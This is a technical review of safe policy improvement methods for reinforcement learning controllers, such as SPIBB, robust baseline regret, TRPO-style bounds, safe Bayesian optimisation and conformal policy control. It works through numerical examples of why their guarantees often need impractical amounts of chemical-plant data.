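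Rejections become much more common as batches get longer. In the steam example, the average squared weight doubles with every decision. If all returns are close to 0.6, ten-decision batches need about 340 times as many records as two-decision batches for the same precision. Thomas and colleagues' search can reduce this problem by choosing a mixture of the new policy and the incumbent. A policy halfway between the two chooses high steam with probability 0.4, which cuts the variance of the ten-decision weight from 1,023 to about 8 but makes only half the change. If the incumbent never takes some action, the records contain no batches with that action to reweight, so the method underestimates any policy that relies on it.

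### Testing both policies against the same model

Engineers can also build a model of the plant from the records and keep track of where it is unreliable. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, build a set of plausible models from the records, much as CUCRL2 does. They measure the error in the estimated probabilities of the next state by adding up the absolute differences from the true probabilities, a total that can't exceed 2. For a plant with $S$ states and $A$ actions, all the errors stay, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

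$$e=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times that state and action occurred together. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 5 per cent, 700 visits give a limit of 0.27 and 200 visits give 0.50. Five visits give 3.16. This is a *vacuous bound*, one that is correct but rules nothing out, because no error can be larger than 2.

The obvious test, which requires the new policy's worst return in any plausible model to beat the baseline's best, can reject a policy that is better than the baseline in every one of those models. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline at a step that the model describes exactly. Both policies then reach a state where they take the same action, which might be worth +10 or −10. The optimal policy therefore earns 11 or −9, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The test compares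 −9 with 10 and rejects the optimal policy, and it would reject the baseline too, since −10 is also less than 10.

Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies *within* each plausible model and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\ \text{plausible}}\big(J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_b)\big)$$

In the example, the optimal policy's advantage is 1 in both models, so the policy passes. Because the baseline has zero advantage over itself, the solution can't be worse than the baseline as long as the true plant is among the plausible models.

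The best policy may choose between actions at random. If one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first plausible model and by 0 in the second, and another does the reverse, neither action alone guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average gain of 0.5. However, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues' practical version assumes that the model makes no errors about the baseline's own actions, because the records contain many of them.

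They tested this version on a battery that buys and sells electricity. Physics describes the charging well, so they only had to use the records to estimate the probabilities of moving between ten price levels, instead of the outcomes of 1,000 combinations of state and action. In most cases, the practical version improved on the baseline more than the other methods did, averaged over five runs. A process engineer could reduce the data needed in the same way by treating a tank's mass balance as known and estimating only the feed.

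Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) object in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the practical version has no formal proof. If the baseline takes every action some of the time, this version also treats the whole model as exact, so it doesn't protect against the model's errors.

### Copying the incumbent where records are few

Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, lets the new policy differ from the baseline only where the records are plentiful. Engineers set a threshold $N$, and the algorithm marks every state-action pair that appears $N$ times or fewer in the records. It then uses a model estimated from the records to calculate the long-run value of each action. In every state, each marked action keeps the probability the baseline gave it, and the unmarked action with the highest value gets the remaining probability. The algorithm recalculates the values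 under the new policy and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

For example, suppose the threshold is 100 and a column has been in a certain state 1,000 times. Operators chose the first of three steam settings 700 times, the second 200 times and the third 100 times, but a faulty meter spoiled 95 of the records for the third, leaving five.

| Setting | Baseline probability | Usable visits | Estimated value | Unconstrained learning | SPIBB |
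|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 700 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 200 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.1 | 5 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Unconstrained learning always picks the third setting, whose estimate is based on only five visits. If single results have a standard deviation of 2, an average of five has a standard error of 0.9, compared with 0.14 for an average of 200. Choosing the highest estimate also tends to favor estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose the third setting is really worth 0.5 and the other two estimates are correct. Unconstrained learning then earns 0.5 at this decision, compared with 0.99 for the incumbent and 1.13 for SPIBB.

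SPIBB and the incumbent choose the third setting equally often, so its value cancels out of the comparison, leaving SPIBB with an advantage of 0.14 at this decision. Petrik and colleagues rely on the same kind of cancellation when they compare policies within each model, but SPIBB gets it from a rule that takes almost no extra computation.

### What the theorem proves

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

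$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}-\big[\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat J(\pi_b)\big]$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, and it appears because small model errors add up over those steps. The square root is the largest error the model can have for any unmarked action. Inside the logarithm, $SA$ allows for an error in any state-action pair, and $2^S$ allows for every possible set of next states. The bracket is the improvement the estimated model predicts. If this improvement is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a real gain.

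Laroche and colleagues' first benchmark is a grid of 25 squares with four actions, where returns lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, δ = 5 per cent and a threshold of 20 visits, the first term of the formula is 128. The baseline earns only 0.4, so a certificate that the new policy loses no more than about 128 is worthless. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million visits. Laroche and colleagues suspect that one factor of two in the proof is unnecessary, but without it the threshold would still be about 8 million.

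In the experiments, $N$ is therefore a setting to tune, and thresholds of 10 or 20 work well. The theorem remains true at those thresholds, but the reason to trust them has to come from experiments where the experimenter knows the true environment and can measure how each new policy performs in it.

### Results from 100,000 repetitions

Laroche and colleagues generated a set of records from a benchmark, trained a policy with each algorithm, and calculated each policy's true performance. They repeated this 100,000 times per benchmark and report the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1 per cent. The latter is more informative for a plant that will install only one controller.

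On the grid, a move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Unconstrained learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with very large datasets, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. The worst 1 per cent of SPIBB's runs matched or beat the baseline, except for slight shortfalls when the threshold was low and the dataset covered only ten attempts at the grid.

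The other methods also had weaknesses. One that maximised the worst-case return, without comparing it with the baseline's, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never went to the goal. Another, which subtracted a penalty for rarely seen actions, matched the best methods on average when the penalty was 0.003, but behaved like unconstrained learning at 0.002 and began to ignore the goal at 0.004. Thomas and colleagues' method was nearly safe, but the best version Laroche and colleagues found had δ set to 90 per cent, so the result does not show how the method would perform at 5 per cent.

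The second benchmark generated random environments with 50 states and varied the quality of the baseline. With a poor baseline, unconstrained learning did best on average and in its worst runs, and SPIBB was too conservative when data was limited. With a baseline close to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods avoided falling below it in their worst runs. SPIBB is therefore most useful to a plant whose existing controller is well tuned, and a plant with a neglected MPC might gain more from a less conservative method.

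A variant of SPIBB may lower the probability of a marked action but never raise it. If the five records of the third steam setting had suggested a value of 0.8 instead of 3.0, SPIBB would still have kept its probability at 0.1, while the variant would have dropped the setting. The variant has no guarantee, but it was safer than SPIBB in most of the experiments and usually earned more. This is partly because the baseline mostly took good actions, so an action with few records was more likely to be bad. When Laroche and colleagues collected the records with random actions instead, the original SPIBB was slightly better.

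Both versions need the baseline's probabilities, which a plant with human operators doesn't have written down. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate them from the records. They prove a guarantee relative to the true baseline, with an extra allowance for errors in the estimate. In their experiments, using the estimate lost little performance. However, SPIBB mostly copies the estimate in rarely visited states, where the estimate is least accurate. If operators choose an action 10 per cent of the time, an estimate of that share from 1,000 visits to a state has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, while an estimate from 20 visits has a standard error of about 7 points.

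### Softer limits and a failed proof

A fixed threshold treats 99 visits and 5 visits alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget for changes in each state:

$$\sum_{a}e(s,a)\,\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon$$

The error margin $e(s,a)$ shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so changing the probability of a rarely tried action uses more of the budget. If the margin in the steam example is $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the budget is 0.1, the most profitable change allowed is to move probability from the first setting to the third, raising the third's share from 0.10 to 0.31. The original SPIBB would have left that share at 0.10.

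Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that this soft version is not provably safe, as Nadjahi and colleagues had described it, although it did better than SPIBB in experiments. The proof assumes that the margin at the next step is, on average, not much larger than the margin now. Suppose a state with 1,000 visits leads with equal probability to four others that the plant can reach only from that state. Each then has about 250 visits, so its margin is twice as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption already fails when a state leads to only two others. Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on Nadjahi and colleagues' random environments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and set of records for which it held everywhere.

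Scholl and colleagues repaired the guarantee by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the returns that followed each action in the records. The loss is then at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least 1 − δ, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a realised return. The repaired proof requires the returns for each state-action pair to be independent. In a plant that runs continuously, returns counted from nearby moments share most of their rewards, so engineers would have to use moments far apart and discard much of the data.

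The repaired algorithm performed slightly worse than the unproven one. The best performer in the SPIBB family was again a heuristic that limits only increases in an action's probability, and it has no guarantee either. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) extends these methods to several rewards and builds on the soft version.

### How much data a useful certificate takes

Scholl and colleagues then chose settings that made the provable methods' bounds meaningful, and measured how well the methods still performed. In their test environment, a boat on a river has 25 possible positions and five actions. The reward increases as the boat gets closer to a waterfall, but the boat has to start again if it goes over. The baseline's return is 29.5 and the best policy's is 43.1. The table gives the mean return of the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs.

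| Steps in the records | Repaired soft method | Same, with a tighter error margin | DUIPI | DUIPI's own floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The repaired method certifies a return of at least 21.5 in every row. This is a very weak guarantee, since a boat choosing its actions at random would earn 20.7. The tighter margin accounts for how much the returns vary, while the ordinary margin uses only the number of visits. DUIPI estimates the uncertainty of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of it from that value. Its lower bounds are far more useful, but they are approximate because they assume a normal distribution and ignore correlations between the estimates. All the methods' lower bounds held in every run, although the settings allowed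 them to fail in 1 per cent of runs.

Scholl and colleagues left the original SPIBB out of this test. To certify a loss of no more than 8, it would need about 2 million records of an action in a given state before it could change that action's probability there. (Their formula gives 2.07 million for δ = 5 per cent. The 1.83 million they print for that δ matches δ = 95 per cent.) A plant that makes one decision every three minutes would take about 12 years to collect that many records, even if it took the same action in the same state every time.

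Much of this requirement comes from the $2^S$ in the logarithm, which makes the required number of visits grow in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by treating each step as a chain of yes-or-no questions. If the plant can move to states A, B or C, the first question is whether it moves to A, and if it doesn't, the second is whether it moves to B. Each question has only two possible answers, so the proof no longer has to cover every group of next states. The chain adds imaginary states, but they increase the required number of visits only through the logarithm of their number.

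Putting two outcomes into SPIBB's formula and counting the imaginary states lowers the number of visits required for the boat by a little under half. With 1,000 states and five actions, the number falls by a factor of more than 30. The imaginary states appear only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change and the same policy gets a better certificate. The factor $1/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ still applies, so halving the tolerance quadruples the visits required.

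### Certifying again after every update

Thomas and colleagues proposed running their procedure repeatedly as new records arrive, so that the controller improves in certified steps. Their paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 5 per cent, the limit reaches 50 per cent after ten rounds and 100 per cent after twenty, where it guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the limit after ten would be 40 per cent. Thomas notes that because the rounds share some data, nobody has shown whether this lower limit applies.

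Engineers can keep the total risk at 5 per cent by dividing it among the planned updates. The pH controller that Bloor and colleagues describe received an update every day, so each of a year's certificates could have a failure probability of about 0.014 per cent. The number of visits needed depends only on the logarithm of δ, so it grows much more slowly than the number of updates. SPIBB's requirement for the 25-square grid would rise by 23 per cent, and Thomas and colleagues' capped formula would require about 2.6 times as many batches. If the number of updates is unknown, update number $k$ can use δ/(k(k+1)), because these fractions never add up to more than δ.

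The tolerance also accumulates. If each new policy may lose 1 per cent relative to the one before, ten updates can leave the plant almost 10 per cent below the original controller even though every certificate holds. Comparing every candidate with the original controller prevents this, but that controller's records go out of date once the plant stops running it, as happens with the base period of an APC audit. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees become approximate if the process changes.

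In each round, *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces the current driving policy with a candidate if a bootstrap lower limit on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. This is meant to improve performance steadily. The rule allows for error in the candidate's estimate but not in the current policy's. If the test data happen to make the current policy look worse than it is, a worse candidate can replace it and become the baseline for the next round.

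Repeated updates also change which version of SPIBB is preferable. The original version keeps choosing the third steam setting 10 per cent of the time. After another 1,000 visits to that state, with the meter repaired, it would have about 105 usable records of the setting, just above the threshold and so enough to estimate whether the setting is worth 3.0. The variant that removes doubtful actions might have dropped the setting after five poor results and would then collect no more records of it. Laroche and colleagues note that the variant generally performs better, but that repeated updates may be an exception.

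## Do the guarantees hold for continuous controllers and neural networks?

SPIBB and CUCRL2 count how often the controller took a given action in a given state. This works on a grid of 25 squares, but a column's temperatures, flows and valve positions vary continuously, so the same state almost never occurs twice and almost every count is zero or one.

Engineers can divide each quantity into bands. Six measurements and one valve, with ten bands each, give 10 million combinations. A controller that decides every three minutes produces about 350,000 records in two years, or one for every 29 combinations. Three bands each give 2,187 combinations, with an average of 160 records per combination, but one pressure band might then cover both normal operation and flooding.

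The alternative is a formula that estimates what happens between the recorded conditions. This formula is often a *neural network*, which has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a computer fits to data. The proofs must then replace the counts, usually with an assumption about how quickly results can change from one condition to the next.

### Improving in small steps

Sham Kakade and John Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) improves a controller by mixing a small share of a new policy into the current one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) extends their proof of improvement from these mixtures to any stochastic policy, including a neural network.

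The proof uses the *advantage* $A_\pi(s,a)$. This is the extra return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the current policy π, compared with following π throughout. The difference between a new policy π′ and the current one is exactly

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

This average is over the states that the new policy would visit, but nobody has run that policy yet. TRPO instead averages over the states that the current policy visits, which gives a predicted gain $G$.

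To see how wrong $G$ can be, imagine two identical plants, one under each policy. Suppose the new policy moves at most a share $c$ of the probability from some actions to others in any state. We can match the two plants' random choices so that they differ with probability at most $c$ at each step. After $t$ steps, the chance that the plants have diverged is at most $tc$. If no advantage is larger than $A_{\max}$ in size, the new policy's average advantage in any state is at most $2cA_{\max}$, so a divergence changes it by at most $4cA_{\max}$. Adding up these errors over time gives

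$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\ge\;G-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c^2$$

The predicted gain can't exceed $2cA_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This limit grows in proportion to $c$, while the penalty grows with $c^2$, so the bound can certify only small changes.

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and advantages up to 0.1, the predicted gain is at most $20c$ and the penalty is $3{,}960c^2$. The bound therefore can't guarantee an improvement if more than about 0.5 per cent of the action probability changes. The largest gain it can guarantee is 0.025, on a return of up to 100.

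| γ | Largest possible return | Largest certifiable change | Largest certified gain | Updates needed to gain 1% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 0.028 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.025 | 400 |

A controller that decides every three minutes needs a γ of about 0.999 to account for daily electricity prices. Each of the 400 updates would also need almost exact advantage estimates. Using the exact chance of divergence instead of $tc$ helps a little. With γ = 0.99, it raises the largest certifiable change to 1 per cent and the largest certified gain to 0.035.

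The bound is even harder to use with continuous valves. A PID controller with fixed settings always gives the same valve position for the same inputs. If a new controller opens the valve to 50.1 per cent instead of 50, it puts all of the probability on a different position, so $c$ is 1. Engineers could add random variation so that the two controllers' ranges of valve positions overlap. With a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the valve's travel, the bound with γ = 0.99 can certify a shift in the average position of at most 0.013 per cent of travel.

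*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) penalises the average change across the visited states instead of the largest change in any state. This allows larger changes when the new policy differs from the old one in only a few states. For example, if the policy changes its actions in 1 per cent of the visited states, the original bound lets it shift at most 0.005 per cent of the action probability in those states, while the bound based on the average allows 0.5 per cent.

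In practice, TRPO takes much larger steps. It limits the *KL divergence*, which measures how easily one could distinguish the two policies using data. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) says these steps usually improve the policy, and proves a bound on the worst-case loss from each one. With a KL limit of 0.01 and the same figures as before, that bound is 140, more than the largest possible return. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) describes a large gap between theory and practice in this family of methods and tries to narrow it with a bound that is easier to compute.

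Some later papers choose the step size more carefully. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) derives a step size for approximate value estimates. The step grows with the predicted advantage and shrinks as the two policies differ more or the advantages become more spread out.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the controller's parameters to raise return and reduce the risk of breaking constraints. If the adjustments for these two aims conflict, the method removes from each the part that works against the other, then combines what remains. A small enough step provably improves both return and risk. The proof requires exact gradients (the rates at which return and risk change with each parameter) and a limit on how fast those gradients change. Engineers would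 have to estimate the gradients from noisy data, and they rarely know such a limit for a neural network. In an emergency-braking problem, the method met the constraints from every tested state and came within 1.05 per cent of the best result on average.

### Tuning a few settings above a floor

Engineers often want to change only a few numbers in an existing controller, such as the gain that sets how strongly a PID loop reacts. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* searches for better values on the running system while trying to keep every trial above a performance floor. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including untried ones. The margin widens with distance from the tested settings. A search goes like this:

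1. Engineers score the existing controller and set a floor, for example at 95 per cent of that score.
2. The Gaussian process estimates the score $\mu(x)$ of each setting $x$, with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$.
3. The algorithm treats a setting as safe if $\mu(x)-b\,\sigma(x)$ is no lower than the floor. A larger $b$ makes it more cautious.
4. Among the safe settings, it considers those that could be the best and those that could show further settings to be safe. It tries the most uncertain of them.
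5. It adds the result to its data and returns to step 2.

This floor is stricter than the one in conservative bandits because it applies to each trial separately, so good results in earlier trials can't make up for a bad one.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes the first use of the method on a real robot, a four-rotor drone. It concludes that the method can tune the controller without risking dangerous and expensive failures. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several constraints at once, so a plant's operators could set separate minimums for profit and product purity.

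Each trial's safety depends on how smooth the engineers assume performance to be. Suppose the existing gain scores 1.00 with negligible measurement noise, and other gains typically score within 0.1 of that. The engineers choose a *length scale*, the distance over which scores stay similar, of 20 per cent of the gain. With $b=2$, a floor of 0.95 and a common type of Gaussian process, they can run the first trial up to 5 per cent away from the existing gain. At that distance, the chance of falling below the floor is about 2 per cent if the chosen length scale is correct, but about 15 per cent if the true length scale is only 10 per cent.

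The formal proof requires an upper limit on the *RKHS norm*, a number that grows with the size and unevenness of the performance function. This limit determines how large $b$ has to be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive this limit from what they normally know about a system. It also warns that simpler choices of $b$, such as the 2 in this example, can make the margins much too narrow even in fairly easy problems.

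In the experiments of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), setting the norm too low led to unsafe trials. A very high norm can stall the search because the algorithm can't show that any new setting is safe. Engineers can't tune the norm in preliminary trials, since those trials would have to be safe too.

An alternative, LoSBO, uses two numbers that engineers may find easier to judge: the largest measurement error and the steepest possible change in performance. Suppose a gain has a measured score of 1.00, the measurement is wrong by at most 0.01, and the score falls by at most 0.02 for each 1 per cent change in the gain. Any gain within 2 per cent of the first must then score at least 0.95. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that both numbers are also unknown, and that estimating the steepest change is about as hard as estimating the norm.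 The paper instead estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data, and does so separately for different regions so that the search can move faster where performance is smooth.

Such a search takes longer on a chemical plant than on a drone. If a column has a time constant of 12 hours, each trial needs about two days before 98 per cent of the previous setting's effect has gone. Thirty trials would take two months, and a change of feed in that time could make a poor setting look safe.

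Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, point out that safe exploration methods of this kind require the system to be reset between trials. Their method instead learns the system's behaviour while it runs continuously. It plans only moves that respect the constraints and return to a known safe region under every plausible model. They prove that, with high probability, the controller gets close to the best possible performance in a finite time without breaking the constraints. The proof still requires a known bound on the RKHS norm, and it doesn't limit how much worse than the incumbent the controller can perform while it learns.

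### Counting similar records

SPIBB can keep its basic rule if engineers replace exact counts with *pseudo-counts*, which partly count similar records. Laroche and colleagues do this in SPIBB-DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Each record of an action adds 1 minus the distance between its state and the current state to that action's pseudo-count, or nothing if the distance is more than 1. If an action's pseudo-count is too low, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for it. The calculation used to train the network applies the same restriction to later decisions.

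The distance depends on the units. If the state is a single temperature, a record half a degree Celsius away adds 0.5 to the pseudo-count, but in Fahrenheit the same record is 0.9 degrees away and adds only 0.1. Adding measurements to the state also reduces the count. If ten measurements each differ by 0.4, the overall distance is 1.26 and the record adds nothing. Engineers therefore have to decide which differences matter before the threshold has any meaning.

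Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds but only nine actions. They trained it on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps and repeated each experiment 300 times. Ordinary DQN, the same method without the restriction, performed much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 per cent of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average when the threshold was 1 or more. Its worst 10 per cent of runs also beat the baseline when the threshold was 8 or more.

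These results are encouraging, but SPIBB-DQN has no safety proof. Laroche and colleagues prove that its training calculation leads to the same policy as the original SPIBB when the number of states is finite. That proof doesn't cover pseudo-counts or the errors of a neural network.

### A running floor without a table of states

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends conservative exploration to continuous states and actions. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, estimates a new policy's return by reweighting episodes from earlier policies. Before each episode, it applies a budget test to pessimistic versions of these estimates, the same kind of test that CUCB-VI uses for batches.

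One version of COPTIMIST draws the controller's parameters at random at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end. This avoids the unreliable weights that long episodes usually produce, because the weight depends only on how likely each policy was to draw those parameters, not on the number of steps. An incumbent with fixed gains would provide no useful records for this version, because it always uses the same parameters.

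Daoudi and colleagues prove that the total stays above the floor in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The floor adds regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The proof requires that each episode start afresh, that policies overlap enough for reweighting, and that performance vary at a limited rate with the parameters.

Daoudi and colleagues' main continuous test was a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The tolerance was 50 per cent and the baseline's return was 17. They were concerned that the proven margins could make the algorithm too cautious, so they capped them at 20, still more than the baseline's entire return. The proof doesn't cover capped margins. With this cap, COPTIMIST stayed above the floor and learned almost as well as the unprotected algorithm, which fell below it for a time. With other caps, COPTIMIST still reached the best policy,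 but was so cautious that it needed more than 5,000 iterations.

Daoudi and colleagues also built versions for neural networks. One uses a network to predict each policy's return and retrains it on resampled records to estimate the error, which gives limits that are valid only as the amount of data grows without bound. Another trains five networks and uses their disagreement as the margin, but has no proof. On two simulated robots, this second version stayed above the floor most of the time, but they had to set an artificially tight tolerance because even its pessimistic estimates were too high. The results are averages over three runs. Even if all three had stayed above the floor throughout, a true failure rate as high as 63 per cent would still be plausible at 95 per cent confidence.

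### Learning a simplified model of the plant

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) train a neural network to compress the plant's measurements into a shorter description. They also train a *world model*, a simulator that uses this description to predict rewards and what happens next.

Compression can hide differences that don't matter under the old controller but do under the new one. Suppose a clean and a fouled heat exchanger perform equally well under an old controller that never uses high steam. The network may treat them as the same condition. If high steam is profitable with the clean exchanger, the new controller will also use it with the fouled one. Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze that shows this problem. An ordinary learning algorithm merged two important positions and scored about 4.8, while their algorithm kept them separate and scored about 8.

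There are two kinds of proven guarantee. The first is that the return never falls from one update to the next, even if an update almost doubles some action probabilities. This guarantee holds because the theorem assumes a finite list of states and exact advantages, which let the algorithm improve or maintain the policy in every state.

The second guarantee covers continuous states. The true improvement is at least the world model's predicted improvement minus

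$$\zeta=T\left(\frac{e_R}{\gamma}+K e_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/\rho-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the average length of an episode, and $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the world model's average errors in predicting the reward and the next state. $K$ limits how sharply the predicted return can change between similar conditions. $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability, and it must stay below $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the update can raise an action's probability from 20 per cent to just under 20.2 per cent.

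The certificate is weak even for very accurate models. Suppose a day has 480 decisions, rewards are at most 1, and ρ = 1.005. If the world model predicts the next state perfectly and its average reward error is only 0.001, ζ is still 145. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, is based on PPO, a successor to TRPO. PPO removes the incentive to change action probabilities beyond a chosen range, but larger changes can still happen. Users commonly set that range at 10 or 20 per cent, far above the 1 per cent that the second theorem allows with γ = 0.99. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored better overall than PPO. Delgrange and colleagues describe these results as preserving "SPI-style properties", but overall scores don't measure how often an individual update made the policy worse.

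### Adjusting the distance from a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy and a more ambitious, untested one. Its method creates policies between the two and uses the safe policy's records to decide how far to move toward the ambitious one. For each action, it takes the smaller of the ambitious policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

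Suppose operators choose high steam in 20 per cent of batches, and the ambitious policy would choose it in 60 per cent. With β = 0.5, the method reproduces the operators' choices. It chooses high steam in 33 per cent of batches with β = 1, 50 per cent with β = 2, and the full 60 per cent with β = 3.

To choose β, the algorithm starts near the safe policy and increases β in small steps. At each step, it reweights the records to estimate the new policy's rate of failures, such as off-specification batches. The estimate includes one imaginary record with the worst possible result and the largest weight. The algorithm stops increasing β before the estimate exceeds the chosen tolerance.

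Suppose 6 per cent of high-steam batches and 1 per cent of low-steam batches are off specification, and the operators' overall rate is 2 per cent. With a tolerance of 3 per cent, the imaginary failure prevents any change until there are about 100 records. With 1,000 records, the share of high-steam batches can rise to 36 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if engineers knew the failure rates exactly.

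The method needs much less data than SPIBB's certificates partly because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average failure rate over all the sets of records the plant might have collected, rather than ensuring with 95 per cent probability that the controller from one particular set meets the limit. The proven limit also includes an allowance for how much β would change if one record were different. If the average change is 1 per cent, a tolerance of 3 per cent becomes a guarantee of about 4 per cent.

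The theorem holds even if the neural network is inaccurate, but it requires exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate in practice. It also controls failures rather than return, so a plant could count every batch that earns less than an agreed amount as a failure, and its average profit could still fall.

The experiments covered medical question answering, choosing training data for prediction models, and searching for sequences in an artificial problem that resembles the design of biological molecules. None involved a plant. In the sequence search, more than 80 per cent of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were eventually unusable. Limiting that share improved the search slightly, but only when the limit was above 60 per cent. That may suit a laboratory that can discard bad candidates, but every action a controller takes affects the plant.

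Prinster and colleagues also assume that the distribution of conditions in which the policy acts stays the same. In a continuous plant, however, the controller's actions change the conditions in which it next acts. Engineers could treat a whole day of decisions as one action, but the day's weight would then be the product of the weights of its decisions. If a new policy makes each of 480 decisions 1 per cent more likely, the record of that day has a weight of about 119.

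## Why do confidence bounds often say nothing on plant data?

Bloor and colleagues suggest using a plant's existing records to assess a learning controller before installing it. But certificates calculated from such records are often vacuous, even when the historian holds years of one-minute readings. One reason is that the formulas assume almost nothing about the plant and therefore need huge samples. The other is the way a plant produces and stores its data, which is a problem that a longer record may not solve.

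### Fifteen years of records for one action

Laroche and colleagues start from a condition under which even unconstrained learning would be safe. Suppose every combination of state and action appears in the records at least

$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}$$

times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that looks best in the estimated model is then no more than ζ worse than the baseline.

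Two measurements, each divided into five bands, give 25 states. With four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 5 per cent, returns of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the fraction in front of the logarithm is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so $N$ is about 8.2 million. At one reading a minute, a plant that stayed in one state and repeated one action would need 15.6 years to collect that many readings for that combination. Covering all 100 combinations of state and action would take 1,560 years.

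Accepting a weaker guarantee helps little. Raising δ from 5 to 50 per cent, which lets the guarantee fail up to half the time, reduces the data requirement by only 9 per cent. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 reduces it more, but on the 25-square grid the best policy beats the baseline by only 0.2, so the permitted loss would be as large as the greatest possible gain.

The formula also treats every reading as independent. If a disturbance missing from the recorded state lasts for hours, the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of readings.

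An earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues depends on the largest model error for any combination of state and action, so a single combination with 12 or fewer visits makes the bound vacuous. This happened in every experiment by Laroche and colleagues. Two competing methods, one that maximises the worst-case return and one that penalises rarely seen actions, include a safety test before installation. The test always failed in these experiments, so a user who followed it would have kept the baseline every time.

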